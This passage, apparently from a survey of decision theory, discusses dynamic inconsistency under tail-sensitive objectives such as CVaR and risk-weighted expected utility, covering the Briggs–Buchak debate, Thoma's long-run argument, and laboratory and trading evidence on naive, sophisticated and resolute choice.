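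After both changes in the second test, the state with the better CVaR also had the better average, so a program that ignored risk should have chosen it too. The program could also move to either state with certainty at any step, so the task never required it to carry out a risky plan over several steps.

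## Is inconsistency a reason to reject tail-sensitive objectives?

Keeping a target, buying a commitment device, planning around later choices and switching to a nested objective all cost the agent something. An agent that maximises expected utility needs none of these remedies, so one might conclude that tail-sensitive objectives are simply a mistake. The main philosophical argument for this conclusion is diachronic, which means that it concerns choices over time. It has two premises:

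1. A tail-sensitive objective sometimes permits a dominated strategy, one that turns out worse than some other available strategy whatever happens.
2. Choosing a dominated strategy is irrational.

In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2015) directs the argument at Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which permits agents to violate the sure-thing principle, a close relative of the independence axiom in Hammond's theorem. Buchak (2015) replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that an agent is at fault for missing a better option only if that option was available. Buying a ticket with a dollar-off coupon is better than paying full price wherever one sits, but someone who has no coupon does nothing wrong by paying full price.

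### Paying twice for nothing

Suppose an agent in the small tree uses CVaR at level 0.1 and, if it gambles, will go right at B by default. At A, it can pay 0.1 to change the default to left. If it does so and reaches B, it can pay another 0.1 to change the default back to right.

| Strategy | Gamble wins | At B, left would succeed | At B, left would fail | CVaR at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, keep the default | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
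| Gamble, pay at A and again at B | 1.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Gamble, pay at A only | 1.9 | 0.9 | −2.1 | 0.6 |
| Sure payoff | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The naive agent pays at A because it expects to go left, a plan worth 0.6. At B, going left is worth −2.1 and changing back is worth −0.2, so it pays again. It ends up with 1.9 or −0.2, whereas gambling without paying any fees would have given it 2 or 0. The fees could be higher, since the agent would pay up to 0.4 at A and 2 at B.

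A reversal does not always lead to a dominated strategy. The naive agent faces a sure loss only when someone charges it for changing its mind. Without those fees, no other policy beats the agent's in every case.

The other agents use the same risk measure but avoid the loss. A resolute agent pays at A and then goes left. A sophisticated agent foresees the second payment and takes the sure 0.3. Neither strategy is dominated.

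Buchak accepts the second premise, so she agrees that the naive agent is irrational, but she denies that this makes its preferences irrational. In her view, it can be rational to have preferences that require sophisticated or resolute choice, and the agent's mistake is to choose naively.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Let u₁ to uₙ be the utilities of a gamble's outcomes, ordered from worst to best. Buchak's theory values the gamble at

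REU = u₁ + Σ r(P_j) (u_j − u_{j−1}), summed from j = 2 to n,

where P_j is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the j-th. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r is convex, as in Buchak's usual example r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to improvements that it may not get, and so more weight to the worst outcomes.

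With r(p) = p² and utility equal to payoff, gambling and then going left is worth

−2 + 0.99² × 3 + 0.9² × 1 = 1.75.

This is the expected value of the worse of two draws, one of the spectral measures in the first section. For CVaR at level 0.1, the risk function is zero up to p = 0.9 and then rises linearly to 1. Since r(0.99) = 0.9 and r(0.9) = 0, the same policy is worth −2 + 0.9 × 3 = 0.7.

CVaR counts as a case of the theory only if the risk function can be flat in places. Wilkinson allows this in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, but Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's 2013 book of the same name, describes the function as increasing, which excludes CVaR.

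The diachronic argument applies either way. An agent with r(p) = p² prefers left at both A and B, but one with r(p) = p⁴ prefers left at A and right at B. At A, the second agent values gambling and going left at 1.54, compared with 1.31 for gambling and going right. At B, it values left at −0.03 and right at 0. It would also pay to switch twice if each switch cost 0.01.

### Whether the better strategy is available

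Briggs describes two ways for a bookmaker to exploit such an agent. The bookmaker can charge a naive agent for switching, and can charge a sophisticated agent to avoid learning something before it chooses.

A variant of the second method uses a bonus instead of a charge. Suppose the agent can either fix its action at B in advance or accept a bonus of 0.1, paid in every case, for leaving the decision until B. The sophisticated agent knows that if it waits, it will gamble by going right, so waiting is worth only 0.1, including the bonus. It turns the bonus down and fixes left, for a value of 0.7. But if it had accepted the bonus and then gone left at B, it would have received 0.1 more in every case. Briggs's example has the same structure, with Allais lotteries in place of the tree and a small "sweetener" for accepting information.

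In her book, Buchak answered that the better strategy is not available to a sophisticated agent. At A, the agent cannot choose what it will do at B, so it can never choose the whole sequence. According to Buchak, Briggs replied that the agent can perform each step, by accepting the bonus and then going left, so a strategy can be available even though the agent never gets to choose all of it at once.

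Buchak's response depends on what an agent is. On what she calls the time-slice view, an agent is a series of selves, each of which decides for itself. The self at A can influence the self at B through penalties, restrictions or persuasion, as it could another person, but it cannot make the later self's choice. This is why sophisticated choice treats later decisions as fixed. It is also a reason to count something as an option only if a single self can choose it. On the holistic view, the agent is the whole person over time, and its options include entire strategies. But such an agent has no reason to treat its own later choices as fixed, so it should choose resolutely and collect the bonus.

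To test the time-slice view, Buchak replaces the two selves with two people who have the same preferences. In the tree, if the first person fixes left, the second person's CVaR at B is −2. If the first accepted the bonus and the second then went left, it would be −1.9. Both would prefer the second outcome, but the first person cannot count on it because the second would do better still by going right. According to Buchak, the standard view is that this result is unfortunate but neither person is irrational. A minority view holds that both are irrational because each should have done their part in a joint plan. Applied to selves, the minority view is an argument for resolute choice, and a resolute agent keeps the bonus.

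Briggs and Buchak agree that an agent cannot combine a tail-sensitive objective with sophisticated choice and also hold that dominated sequences of choices are irrational. Buchak argues that sophisticated choice fits badly with the idea that dominated sequences are irrational, and that defenders of expected utility need an account of agency on which both make sense.

Perhaps an agent can plan around a lapse and still be at fault for it. Someone who keeps no biscuits in the house because they would eat them all can still think that it is in their power not to. But this doesn't settle the case at B, because going right is a lapse only by the criterion at A and is the correct choice by the criterion at B. Briggs's objection therefore needs a reason to judge the later choice by the earlier standard, or to judge the sequence as a whole.

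### When a breach of separability causes no reversal

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, argue that whether an agent will abandon its plan depends on the reason for its preference. They start with people who value chances for their own sake, so that a half-chance of a good is worth more than half as much to them as the good itself. Like the mother in Machina's example, such a person may prefer tossing a coin to choosing a recipient. Expected utility theory gives no reason for the toss if outcomes specify only who gets the good.

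In Bradley and Stefánsson's main example, a decision-maker can either give a good to one person or toss a coin to decide which of two others gets it, with a small loss to the winner. The decision-maker may prefer the toss because it spreads the chances. Once the coin has landed, however, giving the good to the first person would avoid the loss, so a reversal seems likely. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the toss gave two people a fair chance, and that ignoring its result would destroy this benefit. The decision-maker therefore still has a reason to carry out the plan.

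The same reasoning explains why the mother should refuse a second toss. If she tossed again whenever the first toss favoured Abigail, Benjamin's overall chance would be three-quarters.

This defence gives up consequentialism, unless one counts past chances as part of the outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson do not extend it to ordinary risk aversion. In a sequential version of the Allais problem, the agent first learns whether it will get a choice. If it does, it chooses between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. An agent that wants to eliminate risk, or the regret of ending up with nothing, can take the million. This holds regardless of what it might have won or lost had it not reached the choice, though Machina would disagree.

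For risk aversion, Bradley and Stefánsson give up reduction instead. Their agent would prefer the gamble if it had to choose before the draw, but if it will choose afterwards, it plans from the start to take the million, so it never abandons a plan. In the small tree, this agent would plan to go right at B whenever it had to decide there, even if it would choose left in a one-stage version of the problem.

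The argument fits some cautious agents better than others. Bradley and Stefánsson say that an agent that wants to eliminate risk should prefer to choose after the draw, when a certain outcome is available. An agent that maximises CVaR at A would rather commit to going left in advance, as in the bonus example. A desire for certainty explains why an agent would go right at B, but justifying the original plan to go left requires a reason to care about the tail of the whole distribution as seen from A.

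### Averaging over a lifetime

Resolute choice lets an agent collect the bonus, but it may also remove much of the agent's caution. *Risk aversion and the long run* (Thoma, 2019) opens with a conversation reported by the economist Paul Samuelson, in which a colleague refused a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Together, the hundred bets have an average gain of $5,000 and a less than 0.5 per cent chance of a loss.

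Risk-weighted expected utility seems to explain these preferences. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, a single bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25, and a series of a hundred is worth $4,004.56. Even a series of three is worth accepting.

Suppose the colleague faces one bet a day for a hundred days. A sophisticated colleague refuses every time, although he would pay up to $4,004.56 to bind himself to accepting them all, while a resolute one accepts every time. Thoma points out that everyone faces a long series of risky choices. A rational agent should try to decide as it would if it considered them all together, so a resolute agent should also accept the single bet that the colleague refused.

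Buchak proved that as an agent repeats a gamble independently, the risk-weighted value per repetition approaches the gamble's expected utility. Thoma conjectures that roughly the same holds for a mixture of different small gambles. If so, a resolute agent behaves almost like one that maximises expected utility, and the theory no longer justifies the everyday caution that made it attractive.

CVaR has the same property. At level 0.1, one of Samuelson's bets is worth −$100. A hundred of them are worth about $24 each, and ten thousand about $47 each, close to the average gain of $50.

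One could let agents decide how many choices to consider together, or whether to be resolute. Thoma replies that an agent with a given risk function could then accept all, some, or none of the bets. The risk function would no longer describe a steady attitude to risk and would give the agent little guidance.

### Risks that do not average out

Thoma limits the conclusion to small gambles that are reasonably independent. Wilkinson argues that the exceptions are too common and important to ignore. These exceptions include choices with very high stakes, near the end of life, or between options with equal averages, as well as some attitudes to risk.

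Even where the argument applies, it can require a very large number of repetitions. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of curing 101. With r(p) = p², the risky option comes out ahead only after more than 300,000 repetitions, because its average is only 1 per cent higher and its results vary widely. Wilkinson says that 11 repetitions are enough, but eleven risky donations are worth only about 1.1 cures by that measure, compared with 11 for the safe ones. Samuelson's bets need only three repetitions because their average gain is large relative to their spread.

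The risk of a single catastrophe can't be averaged out over repetitions. Suppose an agent that uses CVaR at level 0.1 faces a hundred of Samuelson's bets and also, once in its life, a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million. Even if it evaluates all of these together, the agent would pay about $99,800 to remove the risk of catastrophe, which has an average loss of $10,000. The small bets barely affect the amount it would pay, because their total varies by only a few thousand dollars.

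Repetition increases the risk of ruin if a loss ends the series. An agent that accepts a 1 per cent chance of ruin a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of being ruined, and it cannot use later gains to recover. Risks that occur together don't average out either. A hundred of Samuelson's bets that all depend on the same coin toss are equivalent to one bet a hundred times as large.

Thoma's argument is strong against using a tail-sensitive objective for small everyday risks, but it does not apply to the rare disasters for which people usually adopt one. An agent that applies CVaR to its lifetime total can be nearly neutral about small bets and still very cautious about catastrophes.

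### What each side must accept

An agent with a tail-sensitive objective cannot evaluate one part of a gamble separately from the rest. Buchak (*Replies to Commentators*, 2017) acknowledges that a gamble inside a larger gamble has no fixed value in her theory. In the small tree, for example, a plan to go left at B is worth the same at A as a sure 0.7 at B. If the winning branch paid 0 instead of 2, the same plan would be worth as much as a sure −0.2.

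Briggs considers this a practical drawback, because people usually simplify large decisions by summarising parts of them. Buchak answers that some simplifications still work. If every outcome in one part is worse than every outcome outside it, the agent can replace that part with a sure payoff. Changing the better outcomes does not affect this payoff, as long as the ranking and the probability of each part stay the same. In the tree, the sure equivalent of 0.7 is the same for any winning payoff of 1 or more. An agent at A can use this to summarise what might happen at B, but it does not help an agent that starts afresh at B.

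A defender of such an objective also has to choose between the two views of agency. A sophisticated agent must accept that it will sometimes turn down a free bonus and that this is not irrational. A resolute agent collects the bonus, but it must be willing to go left at B even when a fresh evaluation favours right. It also has to give up most of its caution about small independent risks.

Defenders of expected utility avoid these problems, but they have to call the common Allais preferences irrational or redescribe the outcomes. They must also say that Samuelson's colleague was wrong to refuse one bet but accept a hundred. If he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach, expected utility theory requires him to refuse the hundred as well. This is easy to see with the entropic measure, because the values of independent gambles add, so a hundred bets are worth a hundred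 times as much as one.

The required caution quickly becomes absurd. Thoma calculates that if the colleague were $2,000 richer, an extra dollar could add at most 0.2 per cent of the utility that a dollar adds just below his current wealth. Thoma also cites Matthew Rabin's result that the colleague should refuse an even chance of losing $200 or winning $20,000. To avoid such conclusions, an expected utility maximiser must be almost indifferent to risk when the stakes are small. Thoma argues that a resolute agent with Buchak's preferences will also be almost indifferent to such risks.

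## What people and working planning systems do

The Allais choices show that many people violate the independence axiom, so reversals like the one at B could be common. They are hard to observe because an abandoned plan leaves no record. Someone who takes the gamble in the small tree, reaches B and goes right may have changed their mind, or may have planned to go right all along.

### Inferring a plan from choices

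Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, prove that choices from several sets of options can distinguish naive from sophisticated agents even if nobody sees their plans. To see how in the small tree, suppose the agent must choose between a red and a blue copy of the gamble. The copies have the same payoffs but may offer different actions at B.

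| Pattern | Red offers at B | Blue offers at B | Observed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused option | left or right | right only | red, then right |
| Unused option | right only | left or right | blue, then right |
| Avoided option | left only | left or right | red, then left |
| Avoided option | left or right | left only | blue, then left |

In the "unused option" pattern, the agent picks the copy that offers left in both problems, then goes right each time. A sophisticated agent can't do this, because it would know it was going to go right, so it would be choosing red over blue in one problem and blue over red in the other, with the same result at B. A naive agent can, because it meant to go left both times.

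In the "avoided option" pattern, the agent twice picks the copy where it cannot go right. A naive agent expects to go left in either copy, so its two choices would contradict each other. A sophisticated agent has a reason for both choices, because it would go right if it could.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid's general conditions follow the same reasoning. If an agent is naive, there can be no set of problems in which everything on the branches it chose was also available on the branches it rejected. Suppose a sophisticated agent once took a branch and ended with some outcome. If a later problem offers the same branch with that outcome and no new options, the agent knows it could get the outcome again. If it chooses something else, it reveals that it prefers what it chose to that outcome, and these preferences must not form a cycle. When the agent never makes the same first choice twice, each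 condition is necessary and sufficient for the corresponding type.

The conditions assume that each problem has a single best choice. Someone who doesn't care about colour could produce either pattern by chance, so an experimenter would have to charge a small price for the preferred copy. Economists more often look for what Echenique and Tserenjigmid, following earlier writers, call "smoking guns", such as people paying to restrict their own later options.

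A resolute agent that picks the copy offering left and then goes left looks the same as an agent with no conflict. We also cannot tell from the conditions why preferences changed, because impatience would produce the same patterns as CVaR. Most experiments therefore ask people for their plans, or offer the same choice before and after a chance event.

### Choices with known odds

The experiments closest to the small tree use the common ratio effect, another of Allais's discoveries. *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (Starmer, 2000) gives an example in which many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second choice divides every chance of winning in the first by four, so expected utility ranks the options the same way in both.

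The half-and-half mixture of average and CVaR at level 0.1 produces the effect. Under this objective, the sure $3,000 is worth 3,000 and the 80 per cent chance of $4,000 is worth 1,600. A 25 per cent chance of $3,000 is worth 375, and a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 is worth 400. If an agent with this objective has a one-in-four chance of facing the first choice, it plans to gamble on the $4,000 but takes the sure $3,000 if it reaches the choice.

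*Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 1998) tested four principles of dynamic choice with real money and found a violation of one, timing independence. *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* (Hey and Paradiso, 1999) describes this principle as indifference between choosing in sequence and planning the choice in advance, when the two problems are otherwise equivalent. The 1998 experiment found no violation of the other three principles, which include reduction and the irrelevance of past events.

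A theory of naive tail-sensitive choice would predict this result, but Cubitt and colleagues gave different trees to different groups, so they did not observe anyone change their mind. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, add that participants chose before learning the outcome of any earlier gamble. In the experiment in *When Allais meets Ulysses*, the same people faced several versions of the problem. Violations of reduction depended strongly on the size of the probabilities, so the support for reduction may not extend to other probabilities.

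Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tried to classify individuals. Fifty students at the University of York each made decisions in twelve decision trees, with prizes of up to £150, and also bid for the right to play them. In each group of five, the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid, which gave everyone a reason to bid what a tree was worth to them.

Bids and decisions together can distinguish naive, resolute and sophisticated agents. In the small tree, naive and resolute agents would both bid up to 0.7, while a sophisticated agent would bid 0.3. The naive agent would go right at B, and the resolute agent would go left.

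Hey and Lotito found that most students were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and that very few were sophisticated. Resolute choice therefore does occur in practice, at least for small stakes in a laboratory. But the classification is uncertain, because it is meaningful only for people whose preferences depart from expected utility, and Hey and Lotito had to estimate those preferences from noisy answers. They note that people in such experiments give a different answer to a repeated question about 25 to 35 per cent of the time.

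These experiments test whether people's attitudes to known risks lead them to change their plans. They do not test CVaR specifically, because many other theories also allow the common ratio effect.

### Choices with unknown odds

People who dislike unknown odds can face a similar conflict, as in Jaffray's example of the urn and the coin. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) reports a closely related experiment with 157 participants in Rotterdam. A bag held 200 numbered cards, of which 66 were red and the other 134 were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Each colour had equal numbers of odd and even cards.

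Participants first chose a winning colour for odd cards and another for even cards. A correct bet paid €10. Someone who bet on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones would win on exactly 67 cards, whatever the proportions. Betting on red both times would win on 66, so it was worth 5 cents less on average.

The experimenters then revealed whether the drawn card was odd or even and let participants choose again. The hedge no longer worked. If the card was odd, a bet on blue had an unknown chance of winning, while a bet on red won with probability 33/100. Participants had earlier made the same kind of choice from a separate bag, with no chance event before it. Bleichrodt and colleagues counted people as dynamically consistent if they made the same choice before and after the signal, and as satisfying consequentialism if their choice after the signal matched the one from the separate bag.

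Of the 51 participants who were averse to unknown odds, 47 per cent violated dynamic consistency and 26 per cent violated consequentialism. The reversal is clearest among the 22 of them who started with a hedge, of whom 17 switched to red after the signal and 4 kept their original bet. Among participants who were neutral towards unknown odds and started with a hedge, 10 per cent switched to red.

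Across all participants, 66 per cent were dynamically consistent, but this figure overstates their consistency. It includes people who bet on red throughout, who gave up a winning card at the start and so had nothing to reverse later. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that many did so to avoid working out the hedge. If such choices do not count as consistent, the figure falls to 39 per cent.

The experiment supports Karni and Safra's description of behaviour over Machina's, since most people ignored the branch that could no longer occur. It provides little evidence about foresight, because participants did not know they would choose again. It also tests aversion to unknown odds, not the weight people give to bad outcomes when the odds are known. These attitudes are related in theory, because CVaR is also the lowest average over a set of distributions, but someone could have one without the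 other.

Georgalos (2016) studied foresight under unknown odds in a portfolio experiment. Among participants who were not neutral towards such odds, most were sophisticated and only a few were naive or resolute. This is nearly the opposite of Hey and Lotito's result. The experiments differ in the task and in whether participants knew the odds, so we cannot yet estimate how many people in general are sophisticated.

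### Traders who move their limits

The largest body of evidence on broken plans comes from an online brokerage. Heimer and colleagues studied 187,521 traders from more than 150 countries between 2013 and 2015. Most of the trades were bets on exchange rates, and half of them lasted less than 3.6 hours. Whenever traders opened a position, the brokerage required them to set a loss limit and a gain limit at which it would close automatically. Traders could later move either limit or close the position themselves, so the records contain both what they planned and what they did.

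When opening a position, 46 per cent of traders most often set a smaller limit on losses than on gains. Another 32 per cent usually did the reverse, and 22 per cent usually kept the brokerage's default of equal limits. Traders then tended to move the loss limit further away after losing money and to close the position early after making some. Adjusted for borrowing, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit. By the time it closed, the loss limit was 5.46 points larger.

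These changes turned the skew of the returns from positive to negative. In simulations, the initial limits produced a skew of 0.3, meaning that large gains were more common than large losses, whereas the actual returns had a skew of −3.29. Traders closed fewer than 40 per cent of positions at a loss, but those losses were much larger than the gains.

Traders might have changed their limits because they learned something about the market, and they knew from the start that the limits were not binding. Heimer and colleagues therefore ran a series of experiments with 2,621 people in total. In the main one, 295 people recruited online could stake 50 cents on a fair coin toss. Some could play only once, some could play a long series and stop whenever they liked, and some had to set binding limits before starting the series.

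More than 80 per cent of the binding plans set a smaller limit for losses than for gains, and the average gain limit was more than three times the loss limit. People who were free to stop at any time were instead more likely to quit after a win than after a loss.

### Why the coin tosses do not test caution

A plan to stop after losing can turn a series of fair coin tosses into something like a lottery ticket. With three rounds at 50 cents each, someone who stops at the first loss loses 50 cents half the time and wins $1.50 one time in eight. The average gain is still zero. A person who gives extra weight to small chances of a large gain may accept this plan but refuse a single toss. But after two wins, the last toss is an even bet, so there is no small chance left to overweight.

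An agent that judges plans only by their average and CVaR would never start playing, because every plan for a series of fair tosses has an average of zero and CVaR cannot exceed the average. The players were therefore attracted by the best outcomes, so their behaviour is evidence about the upper tail of the distribution rather than the lower tail, which CVaR measures.

Heimer and colleagues conclude that overweighting small probabilities cannot explain the whole pattern either. Cumulative prospect theory fits best. In this theory, people also judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and become less sensitive to each further gain or loss. Someone who has already lost is therefore less bothered by losing more, while a win would bring them back to even.

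Caution about the tail can produce part of this pattern if the risk is favourable on average. Rudloff and colleagues' investor dropped a plan to take risks after a good first period. That investor cuts gains early, as the traders did, but never chases losses.

### Demand for commitment

In the coin-toss experiments, more people accepted the first toss when they could bind themselves to their limits than when they could not. Like sophisticated agents, some of them must have foreseen that they would otherwise break their plans.

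Heimer and colleagues then tried limits that people could ignore. Just as many people started to play as with binding limits, but most then broke their plans in the usual way. A fully sophisticated agent would place no value on a limit it expected to ignore. These people seem to have known that they needed help but overestimated how much a stated intention would help. Heimer and colleagues warn that non-binding limits, which are common in financial markets, may draw people into risks they would otherwise have avoided.

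Measuring the harm from the reversals requires deciding whether the plan or the later choice reflects what people really want. Heimer and colleagues argue for using the plan, based on a separate experiment that presented the same decisions in different ways. Their simulations show substantial losses when judged against the plan. The result concerns players drawn in by a small chance of winning, so it does not settle whether an agent at B should go left.

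### The two-step task

Gagne and Dayan looked for CVaR itself in human choices. They reanalysed data from the two-step task, a widely used experiment in which each participant makes 200 pairs of decisions. The first decision leads to one of two situations with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. The participant then chooses between two options, each of which may or may not pay a reward. The chance of a reward drifts over time, so people have to keep learning which option is best.

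Gagne and Dayan fitted two models to data from the 792 participants who had responded on every trial. People maximise CVaR at a personal level between 0.1 and 1 in the first model, and everyone maximises the average in the second. The CVaR model fitted better for 40.2 per cent of participants on a score that penalises extra parameters. Its advantage over the whole group was small (368.8 compared with 371.5, where lower is better), but it was large for some individuals, many of whom had a level below 0.2.

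People in this task often stay with an option after it stops giving rewards. The usual models explain this as slow learning or a tendency to repeat choices. In the CVaR model, these cautious participants may stay because they know less about the alternative. In a simulation where one option stops giving rewards, an agent that maximises the average switches on trial 10, while one with a CVaR level of 0.1 switches on trial 13.

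Part of this caution may be aversion to unknown odds, because participants had to estimate the chances of a reward. The model combines the two attitudes in one number. It also recovered known levels from simulated choices only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.71.

The data cannot show whether cautious people keep their plans, because the task is too simple to distinguish the forms of CVaR. Participants also never stated a plan, so any reversal would have gone unrecorded.

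Gagne and Dayan propose the grid described earlier as a better test. At level 0.18, an agent with a nested objective heads for the left exit at once, unlike the precommitted agent and the one that re-plans. The three behave more alike at much higher or lower levels, so the test would work only for people with an intermediate degree of caution. Gagne and Dayan also suggest starting by selling participants insurance against slips, which would show whether participants foresee their own later choices.

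### Planning systems that re-solve their problem

A planning program that re-solves a tail-sensitive problem as it goes can, like a person, arrive at a new plan that conflicts with its earlier one. Rudloff and colleagues list energy planning and scheduling, as well as finance, among the uses of multistage models. They report that researchers have often proposed time-inconsistent policies, and give two published CVaR portfolio models as examples.

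Whether re-solving does harm depends first on the objective. If the objective is nested and the model and final date stay the same, re-solving gives the same plan, ties aside. In Rudloff and colleagues' example, an investor with a nested version of the same mixture of average and CVaR evaluates one period at a time. The risky asset turns 1 into 1.25 on average and 0.5 at worst, which gives it a value of 0.875, so the investor holds the safe asset throughout. By the original static objective, this is worse than the best plan but better than re-planning with that objective.

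Rudloff and colleagues say that nested objectives remain uncommon partly because their values are hard to interpret economically. To address this, they prove that the nested value is a certainty equivalent, the sure final wealth that the investor would find just as good as the risky plan.

Their investor has a fixed final date, but many systems that re-plan do not. In predictive control, a robot plans over a short window, takes the first step, then moves the window forward and plans again. A hydropower operator can also plan its reservoir releases this way. A moving window can overturn a plan even if the planner maximises the average. Suppose an operator looks one month ahead and can sell its stored water for 10 now or 12 next month. It plans to sell next month. When that month arrives, the operator can see that the price will be 15 a month later, so it keeps the water.

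A change of plan in such a system therefore does not by itself show that tail-sensitivity caused it. One way to isolate the cause is to run the planner on simulated data with a fixed final date and compare its planned and implemented decisions by the initial objective, as Rudloff and colleagues do. If the difference disappears when the planner maximises the average instead, the weight on bad outcomes is responsible. Rudloff and colleagues' figures come from an invented market with two assets, so they show that the loss can be large but do not measure it in any system in actual use.
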